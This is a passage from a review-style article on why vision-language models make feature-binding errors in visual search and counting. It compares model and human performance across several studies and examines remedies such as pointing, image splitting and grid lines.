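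The analysis has two limits. Each image contained a single object, so the analysis shows how the models encode letters but not what happens when several objects are present. Averaging over 81 positions also removes most of the position information, which the models seem to use for binding. A model could have a compositional code for colour and shape and still distinguish objects well by their positions.

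In tests on crowded scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. Each scene had 50 letters: one target, about 33 distractors that shared either its colour or its shape, and about 16 that shared neither.

The attention formula shows how this can happen even when the target gets more weight than any other object. With a sharpness of *s* = 2, the target gets more than seven times the weight of any single distractor, but only 17% of the total attention. The 33 distractors that share a feature with the target get 78% together, and the 16 others get 5%. The output is therefore mostly a mixture of objects that share only one feature with the target.

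However, attention to similar distractors isn't necessarily a mistake. In Guided Search, people also look first at the items that resemble the target, then reject them one by one. A model that answers at once has trouble because it blends them all in the same step. Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that this interference causes the binding errors, but the measurement only shows that the attention goes to the distractors. The evidence that attention matters comes from the repair of the position indices and from the training on pointing, after which the same model gave the target more attention and the distractors much less.

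### What this leaves of the three accounts

These results rule out the strongest version of the encoder account, in which the pairing never reaches the language model. The patch tokens of DINOv2-Large contain nearly all of the pairing information, and the edits to the position indices show that seven VLMs retrieve an object's colour from the patches at its position. If the tokens hadn't contained the pairing, changing the index couldn't have made a model answer with the other animal's colour.

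*Lost in the Slots* reaches a similar conclusion with a different experiment. It runs an image through the encoder twice, once unchanged and once with the background blacked out, then combines the object tokens from one run with the background tokens from the other. The encoder doesn't change, so differences in the answers come from how the language model handles the tokens. According to the study, binding failures persist even when the language model gets the full set of patch tokens, and most of them arise in the language model. The encoder could still cause some errors through occluded objects, CLIP's weaker grouping, or the tendency of late layers to merge objects of the same class. Errors from such merging would look like interference if judged only by the model's answers.

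These experiments most support the interference account, in its revised form. Shared features weaken the indices models use to pick out objects, and fixing the indices removes some of the errors. But a compositional code doesn't make interference inevitable. Huang and colleagues' probe found its targets among 18 objects with shared colours and shapes, using one query for each object, and position gives a model a second way to separate objects. The errors seem to occur because words aren't matched sharply enough to patches, which training could in principle improve.

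The readout account is right in the broad sense that the models fail to use information they have. Its narrower form, in which the correct answer reaches the final vector but the output layer picks the wrong word, has good support for counting but little for binding, where the indices are already weaker in the middle layers. A direct test would be to train a probe to read the right colour from the final vector on trials where the model names the wrong one. If the probe succeeds, the error arose in the output layer, and if it fails, the error arose earlier.

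It is still uncertain how much of the pairing information models use in crowded scenes. Huang and colleagues warn that their probes measure what can be decoded, not what a model uses. Experiments that edited or repaired the indices do show use, but they involved only two to 16 objects, while accuracy at conjunction search keeps falling as the number of objects rises to 50.

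## Do people and models fail in the same way?

The interference account predicts that a model answering in one pass will make the same mistakes as a person in a hurry. Campbell and colleagues (2024) collected no human search data, so they could only compare their models with older experiments that used different displays. Later studies gave people and models the same images.

### Nine searches

For *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues asked 1,250 people and three small Google models whether a display contained a solid yellow square or, in rendered three-dimensional scenes, a solid yellow cube. The displays had 4 to 256 objects, and half contained the target. People pressed a key when they were ready. The models (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B) answered with a single digit, without reasoning first.

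| Search | Distractors in the flat displays | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique colour | Blue circles, blue squares or both | Time barely rises with set size | Under 5% errors at every set size |
| Unique shape | Yellow circles, with or without blue circles | Time rises | Few errors, more in large 3D displays |
| Unique material | Textured yellow squares | Time rises more | Miss about half the targets among 256 objects |
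| Plain conjunction | Yellow circles and blue squares | Similar to material | Errors rise with set size |
| Mixed conjunction | The same plus blue circles | Easier than the plain conjunction | 40–50% errors in large displays |
| Triple conjunction | Yellow circles, blue squares and textured yellow squares | Hardest | 40–50% errors in large displays |

Zhang and colleagues ranked 18 searches by difficulty, counting flat and three-dimensional versions separately. The rank correlation between people's error rates and the models' was 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order. The rank correlation between people's response times and the models' error rates was 0.91.

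### Why similar difficulty is weak evidence

A correlation this high requires less agreement than it seems to. If people and models agreed only that searches for a unique colour are easiest, searches for a unique shape come next and all others are harder, and ranked the searches within each group at random, the expected correlation would still be 0.87.

Coarse agreement of this kind may not depend on how the searcher works at all. Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility that the displays would be hard for any ideal observer, a hypothetical viewer that makes the best possible use of the image. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Take an observer that examines all *N* objects separately and at once, never mixes up their features, and has a small chance *f* of mistaking any one distractor for the target. The chance of a false alarm on a display without the target is

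1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

| Chance of mistaking one distractor | 4 objects | 32 objects | 256 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | under 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 3.2% | 22.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.9% | 27.5% | 92.4% |

A blue circle rarely looks like a yellow square, so the first row resembles a search for a unique colour. The lower rows resemble searches among similar distractors. This observer has no binding problem and no limit on how many objects it can process, but its error rate still stays flat as objects are added in the first kind of search and rises in the second. It could require stronger evidence before answering "present", but then it would miss more targets.

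So people and models may use different mechanisms even though both find feature searches easy and conjunction searches hard. Better evidence of a shared mechanism would be a shared quirk that the image itself doesn't explain. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) reports one. Thirty people saw shaded discs that looked like spheres lit from one direction, except for one sphere lit from the opposite side, and were asked which quarter of the image contained the odd one. They were right 91% of the time when the odd sphere was lit from below and 81% when it was lit from above. GPT-4o scored 73% and 55%. Turning either display upside down produces the other, so a viewer with no expectations about where light comes from should do equally well on both.

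Psychologists explain the human result by a built-in assumption that light comes from above, which makes an object lit from below stand out. Burden and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned the same regularity from its training images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did best on spheres lit from below, but Llama 3.2 90B didn't. The most likely common cause is that people and models both learned from a world lit from above. We can learn little from this about whether they bind features in the same way.

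### Reasoning tokens as a stand-in for reaction time

A model that answers in a single pass has no equivalent of a reaction time, but reasoning models write a varying number of tokens before they answer. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, used the number of reasoning tokens as a measure of effort and compared it with 75,910 human trials from a public dataset.

In the feature search, the models had to find a red T among black Ts. In the conjunction search, they had to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. The displays contained 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters. Every model was perfect on feature search. In conjunction search with 32 letters, accuracy was:

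| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

Half of the displays contained a target, and the models almost never reported one that wasn't there, so GPT-4o's 50% accuracy means it answered "no" to practically every display.

The models' effort, measured in tokens, roughly followed the human pattern. In feature search, the number of tokens barely changed, by at most 0.5 per added letter. In conjunction search, it rose with the number of letters for most of the models that reasoned. The table gives the increase per added letter, with 95% confidence intervals for the models.

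| Searcher | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.2 ms | 25.7 ms |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.98 tokens (3.91 to 6.06) | 2.94 tokens (2.12 to 3.76) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 tokens (0.34 to 1.46) | 0.07 tokens (−0.02 to 0.15) |

Across the 16 combinations of search type, set size and target presence, GPT-5.5's average token count correlated with people's average response time at 0.73. For Claude Opus 4.8 the correlation was only 0.21, because it sets its own reasoning length and typically wrote about five tokens, yet it was right 98% of the time. A conjunction search among 32 letters, which GPT-4o failed completely, therefore no longer requires much visible reasoning.

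Token counts may not measure effort, because a model might just write more about a busier picture. The feature search partly controls for this, since its displays held just as many letters and the token count stayed flat. Research on other tasks gives mixed support for token counts as a measure of effort. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), models and people had to infer the most likely explanation, and token counts correlated with people's response times even after controlling for text length. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that a model's token use followed the differences in human response time between easier and harder arithmetic problems at low, medium and high effort settings. In *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, o4-mini wrote more on items that took people longer, but the results as a whole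 didn't support a general correspondence.

Even a strong correlation doesn't establish that people and models reason by the same algorithm, as *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) points out. Token counts also can't measure the effort of a model that skips reasoning, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Wick's experiment, so Wick recommends reading them together with accuracy.

**The resolution control.** Crowded displays contain more small letters, so models might use extra tokens because they have trouble seeing them. To test this, Wick blurred the displays of 16 and 32 letters by shrinking the images and enlarging them again, which smeared the strokes but kept the colours and positions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still found the target at every level of blur. GPT-5.5 used the fewest tokens at intermediate blur and more on the blurriest images. The sharp originals took at least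 as many tokens as the mildly blurred ones.

This makes it unlikely that GPT-5.5's effort went mainly into making out the letters. But the conclusion rests on one model, since Claude Opus 4.8 wrote too few tokens to show a pattern. The control also used only models that succeed at the task, so it can't show whether coarse vision caused the failures of GPT-4o and o4-mini.

Each combination of search type, set size and target presence had 25 displays, so an accuracy figure for 32 letters comes from 50 answers. A score of 98% means one error and is compatible with a true accuracy from about 90% to 99.6%, well above GPT-4o's 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning made five errors in 50, which could differ from one error by chance. The slopes are more reliable because each uses all four set sizes, but Wick presents the experiment as a test of the direction and shape of effects, not their exact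 size.

### Differences in when to stop

People and models differ most visibly when they have to decide that a target isn't there. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people took longer on displays without the target in all but the easiest searches, and they made fewer errors on those displays. This fits the idea that people keep looking until it seems safe to give up. The models' main type of error depended on the search. In the plain conjunction they missed at most 9% of targets, but with 256 objects they reported a target in more than half of the displays that had none. In the three-dimensional triple conjunction they were almost perfect when the target was absent but missed up to 79% of targets.

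These patterns look like opposite failures, but they may reflect a similar ability to tell the displays apart. Signal detection theory separates that ability from the readiness to answer "present". It measures the ability as

*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A hit rate of 91% and a false alarm rate of 50% give a *d*′ of 1.3. A hit rate of 21% gives a *d*′ of 1.5 if the false alarm rate is 1%, a plausible figure for "almost perfect". The rates are averages over three models, so the calculation is rough. It still shows that the models could have extracted about as much from the triple conjunction as from the plain one and simply set a much higher bar for answering "present".

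Models can also default to a favourite location. When Burden and colleagues asked which quarter of an image contained a digit of a particular colour and shape, GPT-4o chose the top right 48% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the bottom left 58% of the time, although the targets were spread about evenly. People's errors instead depended on where they looked last. They did worst in the bottom right, at 54%, probably because they scanned towards it and the three-second display ended before they got there.

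Wick also reports that, for people, each extra letter added 2.8 times as much time when the target was absent as when it was present. The opposite was true of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for which each extra letter added more tokens when the target was present. Wick reads this mainly as a sign that the models don't check the display letter by letter, but also offers the more ordinary explanation that they may use tokens to confirm and locate a target they have found, and stop early when they decide to answer "no".

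Another search task in the same study supports the explanation about stopping. GPT-5.5 looked for a black T among black Ls, so colour was no help. It used 12.5 more tokens for each additional letter when the target was absent and 3.8 more when it was present. People also do more work per letter when the target is absent, and the model's ratio of 3.3 is similar to theirs. The model can evidently work harder when there is no target, but whether it does seems to depend on the task.

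None of these differences shows that people and models represent objects differently. They concern how much evidence is enough for an answer, and that could change in a model without any change in how it binds features. The small models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could not look again before answering, because they had only a single pass.

### Differences that stopping can't explain

The mixed conjunction gives stronger evidence of a difference in mechanism. It adds blue circles to the yellow circles and blue squares of the plain conjunction. In a display of 128 objects that includes the target, a person who ignores everything blue has 65 candidates left in the plain version and 43 in the mixed one. People found the mixed version easier, so Zhang and colleagues think they used a strategy like this. The models made more errors on the mixed version.

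An observer that judged every object separately should also do better on the mixed display, because a blue circle shares neither color nor shape with a yellow square. The attention formula in the revised interference account gives the same prediction. With a sharpness of *s* = 4 and 128 objects, the target gets 30% of the attention in the plain display and 39% in the mixed one.

The original summed code predicts what the models did. An exact sum of features could reveal the target in the plain display, as in the search for a green L, but not when the display can also contain distractors that share no features with the target, here the blue circles. The blue circles also complete feature triplets, which can lead a model to report a yellow square, and the models did tend to answer "present" on these displays. Greater variety among the distractors is another possible cause.

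The bias towards "present" complicates this result, because it could raise the error rate even if the models extracted just as much from the image. Burden and colleagues used a task that avoids this bias because the target is always present. People and models had to find a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s, with up to 99 distractors, and say which quarter of the image it was in. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

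| What sets the target apart | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 98% | 85% | 68% | 55% |
| Shape, with all digits in one colour | 64% | 56% | 59% | 42% |
| Combination of colour and shape | 69% | 41% | 37% | 31% |

People did slightly better when the target was defined by both colour and shape than when it was defined by shape alone, while all three models did worse, by 11 to 22 points. In the combined search, some distractors have the target's shape in the wrong colour. Attending only to the target's colour rules these out, but a searcher who confuses which colour goes with which shape is misled by them. The comparison is imperfect because people saw fewer of the images and no targets near the borders between quarters. But the reversal in all three models fits the one in Zhang and colleagues' data.

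Training didn't easily remove this weakness. Burden and colleagues trained GPT-4o on up to 1,000 examples of the search by shape alone. Its accuracy on that search rose from 57% to 83%, and it also got better at finding a T among Ls, but not at the search that combined colour and shape. In older experiments, people who practised a conjunction search for many sessions also improved, and the skill transferred only partly to other searches.

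Wick found another difference with plain bars. People quickly find a tilted bar among vertical ones but are slow to find a vertical bar among tilted ones, so they should find it easy to see that no bar is tilted. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most trouble with this case. When all the bars were vertical and it was asked whether one was tilted, it was right 51 times out of 100, compared with 96 when all the bars were tilted and it was asked about a vertical one. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on either task, but wrote a median of 241 tokens for the first and 69 for the second. Part of the difference may come from the wording of the two questions, which Wick did not control for.

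### Does human reaction time predict where models fail?

Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) argue in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* that people solve hard visual problems by looking at one part after another, and that models can do this only in words. If so, models should be least accurate on the problems that take people longest.

They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL on three tasks:

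- **Geometry:** pick the one drawing of six that breaks a geometric rule. Across 37 rules, human reaction time and model accuracy correlated at −0.73.
- **Counting:** count one to eight irregular shapes, which could be separate or overlapping, and all one colour or all different. The correlation was −0.97.
- **Mental rotation:** decide whether two rotated letters are the same or mirror images. The correlation was −0.88 across angles up to 90 degrees.

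As with search, these correlations show that the tasks get harder for both people and models, but they don't show that serial processing is the reason. More shapes make counting slower for people and less accurate for models, and any two quantities that change steadily with the number of shapes will correlate strongly. In the geometry task, human accuracy predicted model accuracy about as well (0.75) as human reaction time did.

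Giving models ways to work step by step is a better test. Budny and colleagues did this with reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4) and with a version of o3 that could crop and rotate images. For eight shapes, the shares of correct counts were:

| | Separate, one colour | Separate, different colours | Overlapping, one colour | Overlapping, different colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
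| People | 96.9% | 93.8% | 73.5% | 73.9% |
| Models without reasoning | 58.5% | 75.0% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| Reasoning models | 79.2% | 99.3% | 8.7% | 29.3% |
| o3 with image tools | 100% | 100% | 10.0% | 28.0% |

Image tools also raised accuracy on difficult rotations to 88.8%, above people's 75.2%, while the reasoning models stayed at 48.4%, about chance. For separate shapes and rotations, then, models did worse than people because they lacked a suitable way to work in steps.

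With overlapping shapes, however, neither reasoning nor tools brought the models anywhere near human performance, and cropping can't isolate a shape that others partly cover. Budny and colleagues conclude that models need a visual form of step-by-step processing. The result is equally consistent with an encoder that doesn't separate the shapes, in which case revisiting the same tokens wouldn't help.

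Colour also helped models much more than people. Across all the overlapping images, using different colours raised the accuracy of models without reasoning from 43.9% to 61.7%, but raised people's accuracy only from 69.9% to 71.8%. Budny and colleagues attribute this to language, because a model can list a red shape and a green shape but has no separate names for two grey ones. This explanation is less convincing because the models gained about as much from colour when the prompt asked only for a number as when it told them to count one at a time. It remains possible, since the shorter prompt didn't forbid them to describe the shapes.

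### Beyond search displays

Across a wider range of tasks, people and models differ even in which ones are difficult for them. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025), in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51 tests that clinicians and psychologists use with people. Clinicians treat a score more than two standard deviations below the healthy average as a sign of impairment. On the 50 tests that allowed this comparison, each model scored below that threshold 16 to 18 times, whereas a healthy person would do so about once by chance.

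The models named ordinary objects as well as people did or slightly better. They did much worse at comparing the lengths or orientations of lines and at tasks with overlapping shapes, which most people find trivial. Some people with visual impairments have similar difficulties, but in a release from the University of Auckland, *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), Storrs calls the pattern "incredibly rare" in humans. Storrs suggests that captions name many objects but seldom describe the exact size, shape and position of lines. This suggests that the failures come from what the models learned, since interference between objects can't by itself explain why comparing two lines is so hard.

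These were 2024 models, but some of the mismatch persisted in the next generation. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks that require comparing two images, jumping from one clue to the next, or following a continuous line. The models barely did better than guessing on two variants that are trivial for people.

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compares where people look with where models attend. A camera tracked the eyes of 49 people as they described photographs, and the researchers trained four small captioning models for comparison. In the models that wrote captions with a transformer, as current VLMs do, attention agreed with people's gaze at 47% to 74% of the level found between two people. In those that used an LSTM, an older type of network that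 keeps a running memory, the figure was 81% to 89%.

Although the LSTM models matched people better, they spread their attention almost evenly over all 196 parts of the image, while people concentrated on the equivalent of about 18 to 26. The score compares only the order in which a person and a model rank the parts, so a nearly flat map can score well. Christian and colleagues add that a diffuse map may also better match the glances people make to find out what is in a new picture. Two people agreed with each other only weakly, at a correlation of about 0.25, so the ceiling for the models' scores was low too.

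Visual search is a more specific test because the searcher has a goal. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), maps of the locations that Qwen and Gemma models prioritised were more like people's eye movements when both had the same goal. When the target is in the picture, this may show only that models and people can both locate it. Pictures without the target are a stricter test, because a match requires both to prioritise places where the target would normally be. Even that would show only that models and people share knowledge about scenes, not that they bind features in the same way.

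## Does handling objects one at a time remove the errors?

If objects interfere only because a model handles them together, its errors should disappear when it handles them one at a time. Researchers have tried this by splitting an image into several, training models to point to each object in turn, drawing lines across the image, and giving models a cropping tool. These remedies often raise accuracy, but it is hard to tell why, because most of them also add image detail, computation or text, which should also help if the rival accounts are right.

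### One image or three

Campbell and colleagues tested the simplest version on visual analogies. They made 200 problems from eight shapes and eight colours. Each problem has a source pair of objects and two target pairs. The correct target pair matches the source on both whether the objects share a shape and whether they share a colour, while the wrong pair matches on only one. For example, if the source pair is two squares in different colours, the correct pair also has one shape in two colours, and the wrong pair might have one shape in one colour. The models saw each problem either as one image with all six objects or as three images with one pair each. They also had to name one feature of one object, list all the features, and say whether the objects in a pair had the same colour or shape. The table gives the percentage correct with one image and then with three.

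| Question | GPT-4v | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Gemini Ultra 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 91 → 99 | 99 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 56 → 60 |
| Relations within a pair | 80 → 91 | 88 → 98 | 92 → 99 | 84 → 89 |
| All features | 85 → 100 | 97 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| One feature | 95 → 98 | 86 → 94 | 100 → 100 | 81 → 83 |

No model got worse on any question, and GPT-4v gained the most. Gemini listed every feature correctly in both conditions, but its score on the analogies was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Its four-point gain on 200 problems is well within chance. Gemini struggled to compare the pairs, and separate images can't fix that.

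The analogy score also doesn't reflect some binding errors. If a model swaps the colours of a red square and a blue circle in the same pair, the pair still has two shapes and two colours, so the answer doesn't change. This may be why GPT-4v solved 91% of the analogies from one image but listed all the features correctly in only 85% of cases.

Splitting the image into three separates the objects and gives them more tokens. At GPT-4o's low-resolution setting of 85 tokens per image, the six objects would get 255 tokens instead of 85. The model also no longer has to work out which pair is at the bottom left. A model with a coarse encoder would therefore do better on the split images even if the objects never interfered with each other.

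Writing the objects out may help even with a single image. GPT-4o scored 97% when it listed all the features and 86% when it had to name one in a single word. Gemini scored 100% and 81%, but GPT-4v did better with single-word answers.

### How a model points

Pointing leaves the image unchanged. To count shapes, the model might write "x1 = 29.7, y1 = 54.7, cloud, cyan", do the same for each remaining shape, and give the total at the end.

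Haputhanthri and colleagues studied how Molmo-7B, an open model trained to point, attends to images. For each point, they located the centre of attention by keeping only the weights above 90% of the maximum and averaging their positions. Of the model's layers, layer 19 had the centre closest to the coordinates the model wrote. The developers had trained the model on the text of the points, not on where to attend, so it learned by itself to attend to each object as it wrote that object's position.

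To test whether attention determines the coordinates, the researchers gave the model the attention map of one point while it was writing another. The effect peaked in layer 19, where a few attention heads, which they call search heads, pushed the model towards the other object's coordinates. The swaps also showed how the model keeps its place. Suppose it is going through twelve objects in its usual order:

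- If it gets the attention map for object 6 while writing the third point, it points to object 6 and continues with 7. It skips objects 3, 4 and 5.
- If it gets the map for object 3 while writing the sixth point, it points to object 3 again and then continues with 6.
- If the researchers exchange the two maps, it points to 6 early and continues with 7 and 8. When the second swap sends it back to 3, it resumes with 9, after the farthest object it has reached.

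The model therefore has a fixed order and some record of its progress. Haputhanthri and colleagues found search heads in Qwen2.5-VL too. Blocking a few of them from attending to the image lowered accuracy substantially, while blocking randomly chosen heads had little effect.

Such heads aren't always necessary. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes similar "gaze heads", which read the part of the image that an internal pointer selects. When all 32 were blocked from the image, the model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases, because earlier tokens read the information instead.

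### Training a model to point

Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly and another to point to the objects first. For visual search, they trained both on 2,000 displays of 50 letters with one target or none. In the tests, between 1 and 50 of the letters were targets, and the target was a combination of colour and shape that had never been a target in training. Both copies were almost perfect with one target. More targets should make the task easier, but only the pointing copy stayed accurate as the number of targets increased.

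Some of this generalization comes free with the procedure, because the pointing copy stops at the first target. If *k* of *N* objects are targets and the model visits them in an order unrelated to where the targets are, the average number of objects it has to point to is

(*N* + 1) / (*k* + 1)

For 50 letters, this is 25.5 with one target and 4.6 with ten, so each added target shortens the search.

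The direct-answer copy must have learned something narrower, perhaps to look for a single letter unlike all the others. But when there was only one target, it found that target in one pass among 49 distractors that each shared the target's colour or shape, even for new combinations. This would be impossible if interference set a hard limit on what one pass can do. Training can apparently reduce the interference a great deal, at least on displays like those in the training set.

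For counting, the researchers trained both copies on images of up to 10 objects and tested them on images of 11 to 15. They also trained them on images with moderately varied objects and tested them on highly varied ones, and the reverse. The pointing copy generalized well in every condition, while the direct-answer copy's accuracy dropped to 0% on the larger counts. On photographs, the pointing copy also generalized better, but both copies had trouble even with counts they had seen in training.

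An accuracy of exactly 0% looks more like a readout failure than interference, because interference should produce occasional correct answers. During training, the direct-answer copy never had to give an answer above 10, just as the Go-board model never had to give one above 49. The pointing copy numbers its points, so it can continue from 10 to 11 the way a language model continues any list.

### What the coordinates contribute

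Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Getting to the Point*, ran a similar comparison on four models, training them on images of one to nine shapes and testing them on 10 to 18. For the models that learned to point, they scored both the total the model gave and the number of points it wrote.

| Model | Direct answer | Pointing: the model's total | Pointing: number of points |
|---|---|---|---|
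| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 30.9% | 19.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 32.0% | 46.2% | 95.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 30.2% | 72.2% | 92.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 45.5% | 97.3% | 97.9% |

The direct-answer models didn't fall to 0% here. One difference is that Alghisi and colleagues used a method that adjusts a model only slightly, while Haputhanthri and colleagues updated all the weights, which may have erased more of the model's earlier abilities.

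The last two columns separate errors in finding the objects from errors in reporting the total. Qwen2.5-VL 3B usually wrote the right number of points and then gave the wrong total. Its total matched its own number of points in only 20.6% of the images. By the time it gave the total, each object had its own coordinates in the text, so interference between objects in the image can't explain the mistake. Pointing mostly solved the problem of finding the objects, but three of the four models still had clear trouble reading the total off their points.

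To test whether the coordinates themselves matter, Alghisi and colleagues trained the models to write an "X" instead of each one. Accuracy on 10 to 18 objects fell by 61 to 91 points. Qwen2.5-VL 7B was 97% accurate with Xs on up to nine objects, but on 10 to 18 it tended to write Xs without stopping. The model needs the coordinates to keep track of which objects it has covered.

Two further tests showed that the models were counting the coordinates in the text without checking them against the image. When the researchers supplied the correct coordinates and replaced the image with a black one, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. When they kept the image and removed one coordinate, accuracy fell by more than 81 percentage points.

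Haputhanthri and colleagues tried more variants on the counting task. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which adds computation but no information about the objects. In others, it wrote dots in place of each object's coordinates before describing the object, or gave the coordinates after the description. None did as well as writing the coordinates first. This result makes sense if binding depends on position, because the model selects a place before it names the colour and shape there.

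### Untrained pointing, and how well current models count

Asking a model to go through the objects one by one, without training it to, mostly doesn't help. On the images of 10 to 18 shapes, InternVL3.5's accuracy fell from 46.8% to 24.4% when Alghisi and colleagues prompted it to point first, and to 20.3% when it reasoned first. The small Gemma 4 E4B scored 22.5% with a direct answer, 16.6% with pointing and 21.3% with reasoning.

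Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine models, some from 2026, and let them draw numbered tags on the image. After each round of tags, the model saw the marked image and could add more. The table shows the largest number of black dots up to which at least 80% of a model's direct answers were exactly right, and its accuracy on images of up to 60 dots and on photographs of 8 to 80 objects. The models answered with only a number, but most of those that can reason did that in hidden text first.

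| Model | Reliable up to | Median reasoning tokens | Dots: direct | Dots: tags | Photos: direct | Photos: tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 480 | 100% | 94% | 52% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 482 | 96% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 0 | 72% | 62% | 24% | 21% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 128 | 48% | 18% | 12% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 122 | 36% | 50% | 23% | 22% |
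| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 0 | 48% | 36% | 25% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 0 | 52% | 38% | 11% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 54% | 28% | 14% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 1,894 | 66% | 50% | 22% | 19% |

The best of these models count plain dots far beyond the subitizing range, the few objects people can count at a glance, so they don't show the sharp drop in accuracy after five objects that Campbell and colleagues found in 2024. Photographs are still hard, and even the two strongest Gemini models were right on only about 20% of those with 61 to 80 objects. The nine models tested don't include the most capable ones of late 2026, which may do better. In Wick's conjunction search experiment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were already 98% accurate with 32 letters.

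Reasoning explains only part of the differences. When Jia and colleagues turned it off, GPT-5 mini's reliable range shrank from 7 dots to 2, and its overall accuracy fell by 9.4 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's range shrank from 7 to 4, but its overall accuracy hardly changed. Grok 4.20 wrote the most reasoning and had the shortest range, though the estimate of that range is very uncertain. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote about 3,100 hidden tokens for an image of 150 dots, or about 21 per dot. Its provider doesn't let users turn reasoning off, so it's hard to tell from its result what it can do in a single pass.

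How a model uses its steps matters more than how many it takes. When asked to think aloud about images with 80 or more dots, Gemini 3.7 Flash counted row by row in 6 replies, and all 6 were exact. In the other 24, it divided the image into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added up the estimates. Only 8 of those were exact, and the average answer was about 7 too low.

Tags helped Flash-Lite on dots, and they raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy from 66% to 79% on photographs of up to 10 objects. They lowered accuracy on dots for most of the other models. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to how precisely a model can point. Points that miss the objects can't help a model separate them. Gemini 3.7 Flash's correct tags were typically off by 0.16% of the image's shorter side, and GPT-5 mini's by 4%. GPT-5 mini also left about 79% of the objects untagged.

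Limiting the models to one tag per turn did no better than letting them tag many objects in one turn. On dots, Flash-Lite's accuracy was 51.5% with the limit and 54.4% without it, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's was 85.3% with the limit and 94.1% without it. With the limit, Flash-Lite placed far fewer tags on empty background, but both models often stopped before they had tagged every dot.

### Lines across the image

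Izadi and colleagues drew three horizontal lines across each image, numbered the four resulting rows, and told the model to scan them in order. The table gives average scores without the lines, then with them.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, flat images (0 to 1) | 0.48 → 0.73 | 0.34 → 0.66 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.40 |
| Counting, flat images | 12% → 39% | 9% → 11% | 6% → 19% | 6% → 41% |
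| Counting, photographs | 30% → 36% | 2% → 6% | 29% → 32% | 19% → 17% |
| Description errors, flat images | 1.9 → 1.6 | 3.0 → 2.2 | 3.7 → 4.4 | 8.1 → 7.4 |

The gains are largest for search and for counting flat shapes. They came from a single question. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step about the unmarked image worked less well on all the tasks. Telling it to divide the image into four rows also worked less well than drawing the lines, so the lines themselves help.

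Search and counting seem to benefit for different reasons. In a separate test on GPT-4o, the search score rose from 0.48 to between 0.70 and 0.76 whether the image was divided into numbered rows, unnumbered rows, columns or a grid. Counting improved from 17% to 32% with numbered rows, but only to 19% with unnumbered rows, and not at all with columns. Row numbers may let the model keep a separate total for each row, which would move the count into text.

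Qwen2.5-VL's large gain in counting may come partly from a shortcut. With the lines, it was right on 41% of the flat images with 10 objects, 45% with 12, 59% with 16 and 77% with 20, but only 13% with 14 and 10% with 18. The three best results fall on multiples of four, the number of rows. A model that assumed equal numbers in each row and multiplied would do well on those images without counting the objects, although this can't explain the 41% with 10 objects. The advantage for multiples of four doesn't appear in the rendered scenes or in GPT-4o's results.

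Izadi and colleagues argue that verbal reasoning can't repair image vectors that already mix the objects, while the lines prevent the mixing. But probes on patch tokens recovered almost all of the pairing in at least one encoder. The lines could also help by giving the language model clearer positions for selecting objects. Because the lines change the encoder's input, we can't tell from a gain whether the encoder or the language model was at fault.

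### Cropping and zooming

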